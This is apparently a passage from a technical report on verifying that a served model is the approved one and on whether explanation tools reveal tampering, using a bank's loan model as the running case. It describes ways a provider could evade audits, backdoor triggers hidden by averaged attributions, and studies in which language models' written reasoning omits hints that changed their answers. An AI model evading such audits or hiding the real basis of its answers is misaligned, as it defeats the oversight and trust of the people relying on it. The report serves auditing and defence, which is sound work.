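Anthropic's researchers took 192 replies generated by conventional floating-point software and scored them against the integer model. According to Ticong, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. The researchers did not run full cryptographic verification on these replies.

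This count shows that a provider can't serve its ordinary model and later prove those exact answers with FlashProve. It doesn't show that the integer model's answers are worse, or even very different, because a single different token stops a whole reply from matching. If the two versions had an independent 99% chance of agreeing on each token, a 500-token reply would match throughout only 0.7% of the time, and 192 such replies would contain about one complete match on average.

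FlashProve also has a looser setting, which accepts tokens other than the first choice within set limits. Ticong points out that passing this test does not establish how the text was generated. A reply from a similar model might stay within the limits, so the bank would have to know how strict the limits were. The bank would also have to confirm that the proof covered the whole reply, since FlashProve checks only the token positions selected. If the proof covered only the reasons given for a loan decision, it would not authenticate the word "approve" or "decline".

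### Opening random parts of the computation

A provider can avoid most of the computation a proof requires by letting the customer inspect a few randomly chosen steps. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider records the model's *execution trace*, the list of values that every artificial neuron produced while the model was answering. The provider commits to this list with a Merkle tree and sends the tree's root to the customer with the answer.

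The customer replies with a random number, which selects a path from one output neuron back to the input. For each neuron *j* on the path, the provider reveals its value *aⱼ*, the values *aᵢ* that feed into it, and the weights *wᵢⱼ* between them. The customer checks that

*aⱼ* = *φ*(Σ *wᵢⱼ* *aᵢ*),

where *φ* is the network's fixed non-linear function. The weights have to match the published commitment to the model.

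Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons at random. They found that different models often diverge only in their late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the provider had substituted another model. A complete path through the network connects the answer to the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM, a full proof system, took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference on the same machine and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The new method's proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, and it exposes some of the weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also commits to a model's intermediate values and opens selected points, but encodes the values as a polynomial.

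The speed depends on an extra assumption about how the provider cheats. The formal security argument covers a provider that runs a different model and submits that model's genuine trace. In tests with the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5%, every comparison showed a measurable difference. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces by optimisation. None came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks, although the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

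A provider that can submit any trace does better by concentrating the error in one neuron of a layer with *N* neurons, because a random path then has only a 1/*N* chance of finding it. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a thousand independent paths would find the error only about 22% of the time, and the openings would total roughly 3.4 gigabytes.

### Recomputing the answer

If the weights are public, an auditor can run the model again and compare results. This takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the auditor already has all the tokens and can process them together. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier system, TopLoc, that works this way.

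A customer without the hardware can pay two servers to run the same model. If their answers differ, Anchuri and colleagues use a binary search to find where the two computations first diverge. Each server commits to its trace, and the customer asks both for the value halfway through. If the values match, the first difference comes later; otherwise, it is at that point or earlier. Repeating this finds the first differing step in about 20 questions for a computation of a million steps. The customer recomputes only that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

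The method requires at least one of the two servers to be honest, and two servers owned by the same company could easily give the same false answer. Both servers must also use identical arithmetic, because floating-point variation could otherwise make two honest servers disagree. The developer of a closed model would have to give the second server the model's weights, and may well refuse.

### Hiding test tokens in the prompt

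*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the provider runs the model on input it cannot read. Cryptographic methods make this possible but are slow. The customer inserts three secret test tokens at random positions in the prompt and arranges the model's attention so that they do not affect the real text. A trusted party has already calculated the right model's scores for these tokens. The provider cannot tell which tokens are tests, so it has to run the right model on nearly all of them.

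In the experiments, variation between honest GPU runs changed the test scores by at most about 11 in total. A single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, and 8-bit quantisation by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which would detect both changes. A provider guessing the positions of three test tokens in a 100-token prompt would succeed about once in 177,000 attempts.

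Using one form of private computation, the method ran one pass through Llama-2-7B about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system that Pal and colleagues compared it with. The bank would still bear the overhead of the private computation on every request, which makes sense mainly if it already wants to keep its customers' applications secret from the provider.

### Proving only a sample of requests

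Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by proving only a few requests. In IMMACULATE, an auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. For every reply, the server commits to the scores from which it chose its tokens, which takes about a kilobyte of storage per token even for the largest open models. After receiving a reply, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof.

IMMACULATE can audit ordinary floating-point replies. The proof program runs the committed model at full precision, using the same token choices as the original reply, and measures the distance between the original scores and the full-precision scores at each position. Rounding produces mostly tiny distances, while a different model produces many large ones. For LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions with the normal 16-bit weights. The share rose to 1.7% with the 8-bit FP8 format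 and to 11% when the much smaller LLaMA3-8B wrote the reply.

The audit flags a reply if too many positions exceed a threshold. Guo and colleagues set the thresholds aiming for at most one false alarm in 100,000 honest replies. They had only a few thousand replies to test, too few to measure this rate directly, so they estimated it with a statistical model of rare events.

If the server cheats on a share *α* of requests and one audit detects a bad reply with probability *d*, the number of audits needed to catch it with 95% probability is

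*N* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *αd*).

With *α* at 10%, the detection rates from the experiments give the following numbers:

| What the server does | Detection rate for one bad reply | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses FP8, hardest case | 1.3% | About 2,300 |
| Uses FP8, easiest case | 10.3% | About 290 |
| Uses a smaller model, hardest case | 42% | About 70 |
| Uses a smaller model, easiest case | 99% | About 29 |

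These numbers are based on convicting a server after a single flag. To protect honest servers, Guo and colleagues propose running about 3,000 audits a day and tolerating up to three flags.

They also assume that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and cannot recognise the auditor. The last assumption is doubtful if the auditor uses artificial questions or a new account. Detecting a provider that cheats on only 1% of requests would take about ten times as many audits.

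Recording and committing to the scores slowed the server by no more than 1%. In the prototype, an audit runs the proof program inside a trusted execution environment on a CPU, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original reply on GPUs. The prototype avoids only trusted GPUs, although the abstract describes IMMACULATE as working "without trusted hardware". A version with zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the CPU but would require more computation.

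### What it costs to audit 1% of answers

The bank can keep the provider from recognising audits by choosing which answers to audit after receiving them. It keeps its prompts and answers, picks 1% of the answers at random, and demands a proof for each. The provider has already given its answers, so it can't switch to the approved model for the selected ones. The contract has to treat a missing proof as a failed one.

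If the provider has substituted a cheaper model for 10% of answers, each answer has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of being both substituted and audited. With proofs that always expose a substitution, the probability of at least one catch after *n* answers is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

At a thousand applications a day, the bank would have about a 63% chance of catching the provider on the first day and a 99% chance within five days.

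If the provider substitutes only 1% of answers, the probability of catching it falls to about 10% after 1,000 answers and 39% after 5,000. But the average number of applicants affected before the first catch stays the same, because each substituted answer has a 1% chance of being audited, so an audit catches the provider, on average, at the hundredth substitution. The bank should therefore keep enough records to reopen a few hundred decisions.

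At FlashProve's speed, the bank's ten daily proofs would take about a minute and a half on one H100. For a large provider, the relative increase in GPU time is more informative. A proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as prompt processing, so proving 1% of requests would add 70% to 95% to the GPU time needed to process all requests as prompts. Total GPU time would rise by a smaller percentage, because writing a reply one token at a time takes more GPU time than reading the same number of tokens. Auditing one request in a thousand would reduce the added GPU time to 7% to 9.5% of prompt-processing time, but the bank would need about ten times as many answers to have the same chance of detecting one from the wrong model.

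These percentages exclude another source of overhead for the provider. Since the bank may select any answer, the provider has to generate every one with the integer model and deterministic decoding, or its honest answers will fail too. Guo and colleagues consider integer-only inference inefficient on modern GPUs.

IMMACULATE's test lets the provider keep its ordinary servers, but a single audit is less likely to catch a bad answer. If the provider again substitutes 10% of answers, 1% of answers are audited, and one flag counts as proof of substitution, the chance of catching the provider after 5,000 answers would be about 88% for the smaller model that is hardest to detect and only about 6% for the FP8 copy that is hardest to detect.

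## Explanation dashboards and the case for using them as a security control

A proof of inference can show a bank that the approved weights produced a "decline", but not what in the application led to that answer. Vendors offer explanation dashboards to show this. Software companies built these dashboards mainly to help data scientists find mistakes, but some security vendors also recommend explanations as protection against attackers.

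### What a dashboard shows

Users give Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard a model and up to 5,000 records, and it looks for groups of records on which the model makes unusually many errors. Its documentation often uses loans as an example. Suppose a loan model gets 50 of 1,000 past applications wrong, including 20 of the 100 from self-employed applicants. The error rate for that group is 20%, even though the overall rate of 5% may look acceptable.

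The dashboard also shows *feature attributions*, which score each part of the input by its influence on the output. A global attribution shows which inputs most influence the model's decisions across all applications, while a local one shows why the model approved or rejected a particular applicant. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In Microsoft's example, an applicant called Taylor would have got the loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards.

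Microsoft presents all this as a way to debug models and make business decisions, and its documentation doesn't mention attackers. It lists risk officers and staff in regulated industries who review models with auditors among the intended users. They can export the results as a PDF and attach it to a compliance report. The dashboard works only with certain models for tabular data, in which each applicant is a row of numbers and categories. The bank could use it for a conventional scoring model but not for a language model that reads whole applications.

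### How LIME explains one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) produces local attributions without access to the model's internals. It alters the input and observes the effect on the output, according to *What Is Explainable AI (XAI)?* by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

To explain a rejected application, LIME makes many copies of it with small changes, such as a higher income in one and a lower debt in another. The model scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, to these scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that, for applicants much like this one, an extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score.

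The formula only has to match the model for applicants similar to the one being explained. For someone with a much higher income, LIME may show that income hardly matters. The result also depends on how the software alters the copies and which ones it counts as close, so two runs with different settings can give different explanations of the same decision.

### Dividing a score with Shapley values

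Clarify, the explanation tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It treats the features of the application as the players and the model's score as the payoff.

Let *v*(*S*) be the model's score when it knows only the features in the set *S*. A model usually can't leave a feature blank, so the software fills in the missing ones with values from other applications and averages the results. With *n* features in a set *N*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

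*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. The second bracket is the change in the score when the model learns *i* after the features in *S*. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that *i* makes, over every order in which the model could learn the features.

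Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt. It gives an applicant a score of 0.30 if it knows neither, 0.50 if it knows only the income, 0.20 if it knows only the debt, and 0.60 if it knows both. There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

*φ*(income) = ½ [(0.50 − 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.20)] = ½ (0.20 + 0.40) = 0.30

*φ*(debt) = ½ [(0.20 − 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.50)] = ½ (−0.10 + 0.10) = 0

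The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline, and all of it is assigned to income. Debt's value is zero because it averages two opposite effects. Debt lowers the score by 0.10 when the model isn't given the applicant's income and raises it by 0.10 when it is. (The model may have learned that high earners with some debt tend to repay.) A loan officer could easily misread the zero as "debt made no difference".

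An exact calculation needs the model's score for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so the software normally estimates the values from a sample.

### Attribution drift

A deployed model can start to rely on different features than it did in testing. AWS monitors this by comparing current attributions with a stored baseline. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* describes how Clarify combines the Shapley values of many records into one global value per feature, for example by taking their median or the mean of their absolute values.

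The comparison uses a measure called *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which depends mainly on the order of the features. Let *a*(*f*) be the attribution of feature *f* in the training data. The list *f*₁, *f*₂, … ranks the features by their attributions in the training data, and *f*′₁, *f*′₂, … ranks them by their attributions in the live data. Then

NDCG = [Σ *a*(*f*′ᵢ) / log₂(*i* + 1)] / [Σ *a*(*f*ᵢ) / log₂(*i* + 1)].

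A value of 1 means the order has not changed, and Clarify raises an alert below 0.90. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, class rank comes first and the SAT score last. The numerator is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715, the denominator is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040, and the result is 0.69.

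NDCG can miss a large change in an attribution. Suppose a loan model's attributions are 0.40 for income, 0.30 for debt and 0.02 for postcode. If postcode's attribution rises to 0.25 and the others stay the same, postcode is still third and NDCG is still 1.

Averaging also hides rare events. Suppose an employer's name has an average attribution of 0.01 in normal applications, but 0.60 in the one in a thousand that contains a backdoor's trigger. The overall mean rises only to about 0.0106, and the median hardly moves. Someone would have to look at the explanation for that one application to see the 0.60.

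An alert doesn't identify its cause. AWS suggests the live data may have changed, as would happen if the bank began lending to students, and recommends a closer look at the model. AWS doesn't mention tampering. According to its *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the alert file records the affected output label, the explanation method, the type of check and a short description. An investigator would need other records to tell whether anyone had changed the model.

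AWS closed Clarify and Model Monitor, the service that schedules these checks, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using both. AWS advises everyone else to run SHAP directly and publishes open-source code to run it on a schedule.

### What replaces these displays for language models

For language models, AWS's *Clarify availability change* instead points customers to evaluations in which another model grades the answers for qualities such as safety, relevance and fluency. It also recommends guardrails, which filter out harmful content or personal data while the model is in use. AWS says that its managed evaluation service does not replace explainability for tabular models.

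The dashboards listed in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* track these grades over time. Another dashboard, announced in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI Announces New observability capability For Inference Endpoints* (2026), shows how quickly the servers respond and how busy their GPUs are. These dashboards could reveal that a model had begun to insult customers or that a server was overloaded, but they don't explain why the model gave any particular answer. If someone edited the bank's prompt to favour one broker's clients, the answers could stay polite, relevant and fluent.

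The bank could still calculate attributions for a language model by deleting parts of an application and measuring how the probability of "approve" changes. It would need an API that returns probabilities, or enough repeated answers to estimate them. An application of 20 paragraphs also has more than a million possible combinations of paragraphs to delete.

A cheaper option is to ask the model for its reasons. In *AI Explainability Scorecard*, Novack (2025) uses his own judgement to rate explanation methods. He gives the step-by-step reasoning of language models 5 out of 5 for ease of understanding but only 2 out of 5 for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Novack, who works for the AI security vendor Aiceberg, prefers a separate monitor that finds past examples similar to the new answer. He rates its faithfulness 3 out of 5, because it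 reflects the model's observable behaviour and not its internal workings. The monitor would still find the nearest past examples if the model had been substituted, so the bank would have to track how close they were to the new answer.

OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, guidance from a non-profit software security project, recommends checking an AI agent's stated intentions against the software tools it actually calls. It describes a mismatch as "a high-confidence indicator" of corrupted reasoning or of an attack through the agent's input or memory, but gives no error rates. The check doesn't require the stated reasoning to be faithful in general, because an agent that announces a balance enquiry and then makes a payment has done something wrong, whatever the cause. This comparison is much less useful for a loan model whose only action is to answer "approve" or "decline".

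### Who calls explanations a security measure

Security vendors make the broadest claims. Palo Alto Networks writes that better explainability "helps mitigate risks such as model inversion and content manipulation attacks". Model inversion works backwards from a model to sensitive information, and content manipulation alters an input to get a wrong output. The company also claims that explanations give auditors evidence of how a system reached its decisions, but it cites no experiment for either claim.

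SecurView's *Model Explainability Security* argues both for and against treating explainability as a security control. It claims that, once a model's reasoning is visible, "security teams can validate its integrity and trustworthiness", and it recommends automatic alerts when explanations reveal possible risks. But when discussing common misunderstandings, it describes explainability as a way to find vulnerabilities and "not a security control itself". It also warns that attackers can use explanations to plan attacks or steal a model's logic.

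Novack's case rests more on trust and accountability. "If we can't explain it, we can't trust it," he concludes. NHIMG, an industry site, is more sceptical and advises security teams to treat explainability "as evidence, not permission", because people can understand a model and still give it access to systems it should not reach.

Organisations that publish lists of defences give explainability mixed support. *Odyssey* (2021), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, includes it as a defensive measure on the grounds that engineers who can see how a model works can recognise how someone might exploit it. Used this way, explainability mainly helps engineers find weaknesses, and the paper does not claim that an explanation would stop an attack in progress.

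MITRE also maintains MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Explainability is not among the 37 defences in its July 2026 edition, though this does not show that MITRE has rejected it. The closest entries are verifying the checksums of model files, logging inputs and outputs, and watching for drift, which may indicate that someone has tampered with data. Another is returning less information from predictive models, because details such as precise confidence scores help attackers. Publishing an explanation with every loan decision would go against the spirit of that advice, but a dashboard that only the bank's staff can open would not.

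The OWASP AI Exchange lists explainability among the controls that limit the effects of unwanted behaviour, alongside controls such as human oversight and restrictions on what a model may do. *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, from the security training organisation SANS, follows the OWASP project's framework, but none of the guidelines' eight categories is named after explainability.

These lists show what each organisation recommends, but not how well it works. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a *security control*. Explanations clearly aren't one if a control has to block an attack. This report also counts measures that detect attacks, so SecurView's denial does not rule explanations out. The bank still needs to know how often an explanation would reveal tampering and how often it would raise a false alarm, and none of these organisations gives either figure.

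### The argument in four premises

Suppose an intruder alters the bank's model to approve one broker's clients. On the hopeful account, the dashboard shows the broker's name as a strong influence on those approvals. A loan officer sees this and reports it. The bank suspends the model, and its records show who changed it and who was responsible for checking it. This account depends on four premises:

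1. *The explanation reports what the model computed.* If the model used the broker's name, the explanation has to give the name a high score.
2. *Tampering leaves a visible mark in the explanation.* The alteration has to change some explanation that the bank actually looks at.
3. *A reader notices the mark.* The loan officer has to recognise that the broker's name should not matter, perhaps after reading hundreds of ordinary explanations.
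4. *The record lets someone be held to account.* The bank has to be able to connect the decision with a particular version of the model and with the people responsible for it.

The vendors' claims about detecting attacks depend on at least the first three premises. If each of the three held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, the bank would detect only about half of all attacks (0.8³ = 0.512).

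The accountability claim is partly separate. A stored explanation that nobody noticed at the time could still help an investigator a year later, and an applicant may have a legal interest in seeing it. But a false explanation could mislead both. Accountability also depends on records that the intruder could not rewrite.

### Comparing explanations with a stored baseline

The security argument is stronger if the bank compares explanations of the running model with those of the approved one. When it approves the model, the bank selects a fixed set of reference applications, calculates the attributions for each and signs the results. Every week, it repeats the calculation on the running model with the same applications and software settings, including the seed for any random sampling. If an attribution has moved by more than an agreed amount, the software raises an alarm and the bank stops using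 the model until someone investigates.

Because the reference applications in this procedure never change, a new group of customers can't cause an alarm, as it can in AWS's comparison with live data. The software compares each application's explanation separately, so averaging can't hide a change in one of them. It also finds the differences, so staff no longer have to spot an odd explanation among hundreds.

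The comparison also works with explanations that aren't faithful to the model. Even a misleading attribution can be used to detect tampering, as long as it stays the same while the model is unchanged and shifts when someone tampers with it.

The alternative is to compare outputs. MITRE's 2021 paper suggests recording a model's outputs for randomly generated inputs and later checking whether the same inputs still get the same classifications. It discusses explainability separately and does not test whether comparing attributions would catch anything more.

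In the two-feature loan example, it can. The table gives the scores of the approved model and two altered versions for the same applicant:

| Model | Neither known | Income only | Debt only | Both known | Income's attribution | Debt's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Altered version A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered version B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

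All three models give the complete application a score of 0.60, so a bank that compared only that score would find no difference. The attributions expose version A because SHAP also runs the model on incomplete copies of the application, for which the two models give different scores.

The attributions do not expose version B, which ignores debt. A bank that had stored all four scores from the approved model would catch both versions. If a model always gives the same score to the same input, comparing its raw outputs detects at least as much as comparing any explanation calculated only from those outputs. When every output matches the stored one, the attributions must match too, but different outputs can produce the same attributions. A bank that calculates a SHAP explanation has already run the queries it needs to compare the raw scores.

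Some explanation methods read the model's internal values instead of its outputs. To use them, the bank needs access to the weights. With that access, it can usually also hash the weights, which takes less compute and detects a change to any single bit.

A baseline of attributions, like a baseline of log-probabilities, cannot reveal a fault that was already in the model when the bank approved it. To find a backdoor planted by the publisher, the bank would have to recognise it in the explanations themselves. If the bank rents its model, a dishonest provider can also sometimes recognise an audit, because the altered applications that LIME and SHAP send can look unusual.

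Attributions have a clearer advantage when the bank changes the model on purpose. Retraining changes the hashes of the altered files and many of the scores, so neither check can distinguish intended changes from unwanted ones. A comparison of attributions might show that postcode now has ten times its former influence, which would give the bank a specific reason to stop the release. This use, however, requires the attributions to be faithful to the model.

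## Whether an explanation reports what the model computed

Suppose the bank's loan model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the dashboard gives the highest score to her income. A loan officer would probably accept this explanation, since low income is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan. The explanation is *plausible*, meaning it sounds right to a reader, but it is not very *faithful*, because it misreports what the model computed. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but measuring faithfulness takes experiments on the model.

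### Deleting the inputs with the highest scores

If an explanation correctly names the inputs behind a decision, changing those inputs should change the decision. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, test this in three ways. They randomise only the highest-scoring features, which should change the prediction. They randomise everything except those features, which should preserve it. They also copy those features into an example from another class, which should then get the original's label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a gradual version for images that starts from a blurred picture and restores features in order of their scores. If the scores are faithful, the model's prediction should rise quickly.

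A weakness of these tests is that the model may change its answer just because the altered input is strange. An application with a random income and its original debts, for example, may look like nothing in the training data. Retraining the model without the features in question is one remedy, but Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who rely on explanations often have no access to the model. Deletion tests may also favour methods that work by deletion. In Shreekumar and colleagues' experiments, the best method on the first test was Occlusion, which scores a feature by altering it and recording how the output changes.

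### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied saliency maps, which are explanations that highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation that depends on them should change a great deal.

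Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, producing almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Two other methods were harder to judge because their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like those from the methods that failed.

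In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the training examples. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

This matters if the bank wants to detect tampering by comparing attributions with a stored baseline. A method that gives the same explanation after someone has replaced every weight will not reveal that an intruder has changed a few. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a method would reveal tampering, because the test scrambles the whole network. The backdoor that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted altered only about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The bank would have to measure how much its attributions change after an edit of that size.

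Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 tests, passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used specially designed tasks, including pictures with several objects of which only one determined the label. Newer methods still have to be tested one at a time. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its image classifier changed substantially when the weights were randomised. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the method SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order after the last three layers of a network were reset to random values, and only one of the three similarity measures showed a clear change.

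In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They studied *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's internal values into features a person might be able to name. A second language model describes each feature, and the feature's score measures how well that model can then recognise where it is active. In many settings, features from a model with random weights scored about as well as features from a trained one, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. The random models' features mostly responded to single tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that these features may still capture something real, since even a random network preserves some structure from its input. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

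### Comparing explanations with a known answer

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they built the system and know how it works. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each example. They made some features much more common than others, as in real language models, and trained four types of autoencoder on the data.

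All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They found the common features but missed the rare ones. This is a problem for security because a feature tied to a backdoor's trigger would presumably be rare.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, with some parts fixed at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked equally well for editing the model's behaviour. The bank could not tell from the usual quality scores which kind it had.

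### When two methods disagree

For an ordinary deployed model, nobody has the true explanation to check other explanations against. A bank might therefore run several explanation methods and trust whatever they agree on. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

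Krishna and colleagues measured this with six methods on four data sets. Their simplest measure compares the *k* highest-scoring features in explanations A and B:

feature agreement = |top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*.

If two explanation methods each list five features and three appear in both lists, their agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure counts only features that also have the same rank in both lists. For a model that sorted news articles, agreement by this measure was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 loan applicants, with 20 features each, than on criminal-risk data with seven. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, where they scored large regions instead of single pixels.

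Disagreement does not prove that either explanation is wrong. In the two-feature loan example, the Shapley values were 0.30 for income and 0 for debt. Removing one feature at a time from the complete application gives different numbers:

income: 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

debt: 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

Both calculations are correct for the same model. The Shapley values are averages, while the second method measures only the effect of removing one feature from an otherwise complete application. A loan officer who wants to know whether debt mattered would get opposite answers from the two methods.

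When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know which to choose. The bank should at least choose its explanation method in advance, so that nobody can pick the most convenient explanation after an incident.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make a dashboard less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The methods still disagree on models trained in the usual way. In a 2026 example from Shreekumar and colleagues, LIME and SHAP explained why the same network had classified a connection as malicious. SHAP ranked one feature, the minimum "time to live" of the connection's packets, 10th in importance, and LIME ranked it 31st.

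### What language models write about their own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this text can leave out the real cause of an answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. When they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, the models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the bias.

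In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 cases. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

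A second classifier, which began with a keyword search, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two differed much more on some hints:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge model | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
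| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. The 25% and 69.7% figures therefore do not show that models became more honest in a year.

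The bank should also check whether its dashboard displays the model's reasoning or only its final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, mentions of the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of the influenced cases but in the final answer in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the bank's in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. They stated the preference outright in some versions and left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history in others. They then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the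 preference.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The share of all cases in which the answer followed the preference without any record is

unrecorded share = *f* · (1 − *v*),

where *f* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *v* is the share of those with a recorded decision. If *f* is 50% and *v* is 60%, the unrecorded share is 20%. Depending on the model, it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for information from a tool. A loan model that fetches applicants' documents would be in this less favourable position.

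Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed this gap for seven and widened it for four. Gema and colleagues also used another model as a monitor to score answers for tailoring to a preference. It scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one about 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing the monitor the reasoning as well as the answer added at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the information came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points from the reasoning in every condition.

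Some researchers object to tests based on hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to consider an argument that it then uses to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead considers whether the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. By that standard, reasoning that mentions the hint can still be unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer without the written reasoning.

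The objection is reasonable as a point about definitions, but it gives the bank little reassurance. If someone edits the prompt to favour one broker's clients, a chain of thought that omits the broker will not expose the edit, even if every step in it contributed to the answer.

### Who computes the explanation

Whoever controls a model can also make its explanations look harmless, as research cited by Shreekumar and colleagues showed for LIME and SHAP.

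One reply is that an independent party should compute the explanations on a model whose identity it has verified. For an open-weight model, an auditor could check the signed files and run SHAP with its own software and settings. For a closed model, the provider could let the auditor run the same software inside an attested machine. This would prevent the provider from inventing an explanation, choosing a flattering method, or answering the auditor's queries with a different model.

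Verifying the model's identity does not make the explanation method more faithful. It also does not help if the publisher designed the model to produce harmless-looking explanations, because the auditor would be verifying that same model. Verification already rules out tampering with the weights since approval, so the auditor doesn't need the explanation for that. The explanation can still help the auditor understand the model the bank approved.

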